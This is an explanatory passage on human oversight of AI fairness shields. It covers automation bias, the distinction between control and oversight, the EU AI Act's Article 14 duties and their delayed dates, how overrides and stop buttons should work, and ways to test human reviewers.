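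People are also bad at correcting unfairness. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations made participants better at recognising that a model was unfair, but their own decisions became less equal between men and women. In a study of 1,400 people in recruitment and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Someone who can overrule a fairness shield may therefore undo its corrections.

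### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish two tasks that regulators often confuse. *Control* means preventing failures, before or while a system runs. *Oversight* means reviewing what has happened or setting policy, so that people can detect failures, repair the damage and keep them from happening again. A shield is a form of control, while an engineer who studies its interventions every week and adjusts the specification provides oversight.

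Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each case in time. When a car chooses an action every second, no person can judge each one in time. Where there is time, a person who merely approves what a program has already decided provides only what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of oversight. Oversight requires reviewers to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. Explanations of a shield are probably most useful for oversight, because reviewers have time to read them.

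Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses "human oversight" for both tasks. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver high-risk systems in a form that enables the people in charge, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
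- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk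 systems, on quality management, had just appeared and that the rest were still in development. Regulation 2026/1744 also extended the exception for sensitive data, as proposed, so organisations that merely use an AI system may now process such data to correct bias, under the same strict conditions.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement given the evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on providers and so failing to adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also predicts that the requirement will be hard to enforce.

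### Overriding a shield without losing the rule

Letting an overseer override a system can conflict with a shield's guarantee. If an overseer hires a twelfth speaker of language A for the team of 20, no later decision can restore the balance. A bank with many decisions still to come can record the override in the trace like any other decision, and the shield can compensate later, though this disadvantages other applicants. Before overseers confirm an override, the interface should show them whether later decisions can compensate for it.

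A stop button should trigger a fallback action that the designers have checked, because halting isn't always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane is still in danger, so its button could make the car pull over instead.

To keep reviewers alert, the EDPS recommends having them record their own judgement before they see the system's, which suits hiring but not driving. It also recommends having a second person assess the same case independently and including examples of the system's failures in training. At airports, software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells the operators whether they noticed. A bank could test the people who review a shield's corrections in a similar way, by adding a few deliberately wrong corrections to the review queue before they affect anyone. Counting how many the reviewers catch would measure their ability to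 spot errors, which VioGén's 95 percent figure can't do.

A rule that is too lax produces no interventions to review, so reviewers also have to sample decisions that the shield did not change. If 1 percent of these contain a certain error, a random sample of 200 has a 13 percent chance of missing it (0.99²⁰⁰). If the error occurs only in a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and affects 1 percent of that group, the chance rises to 82 percent, so the bank has to sample that group separately.
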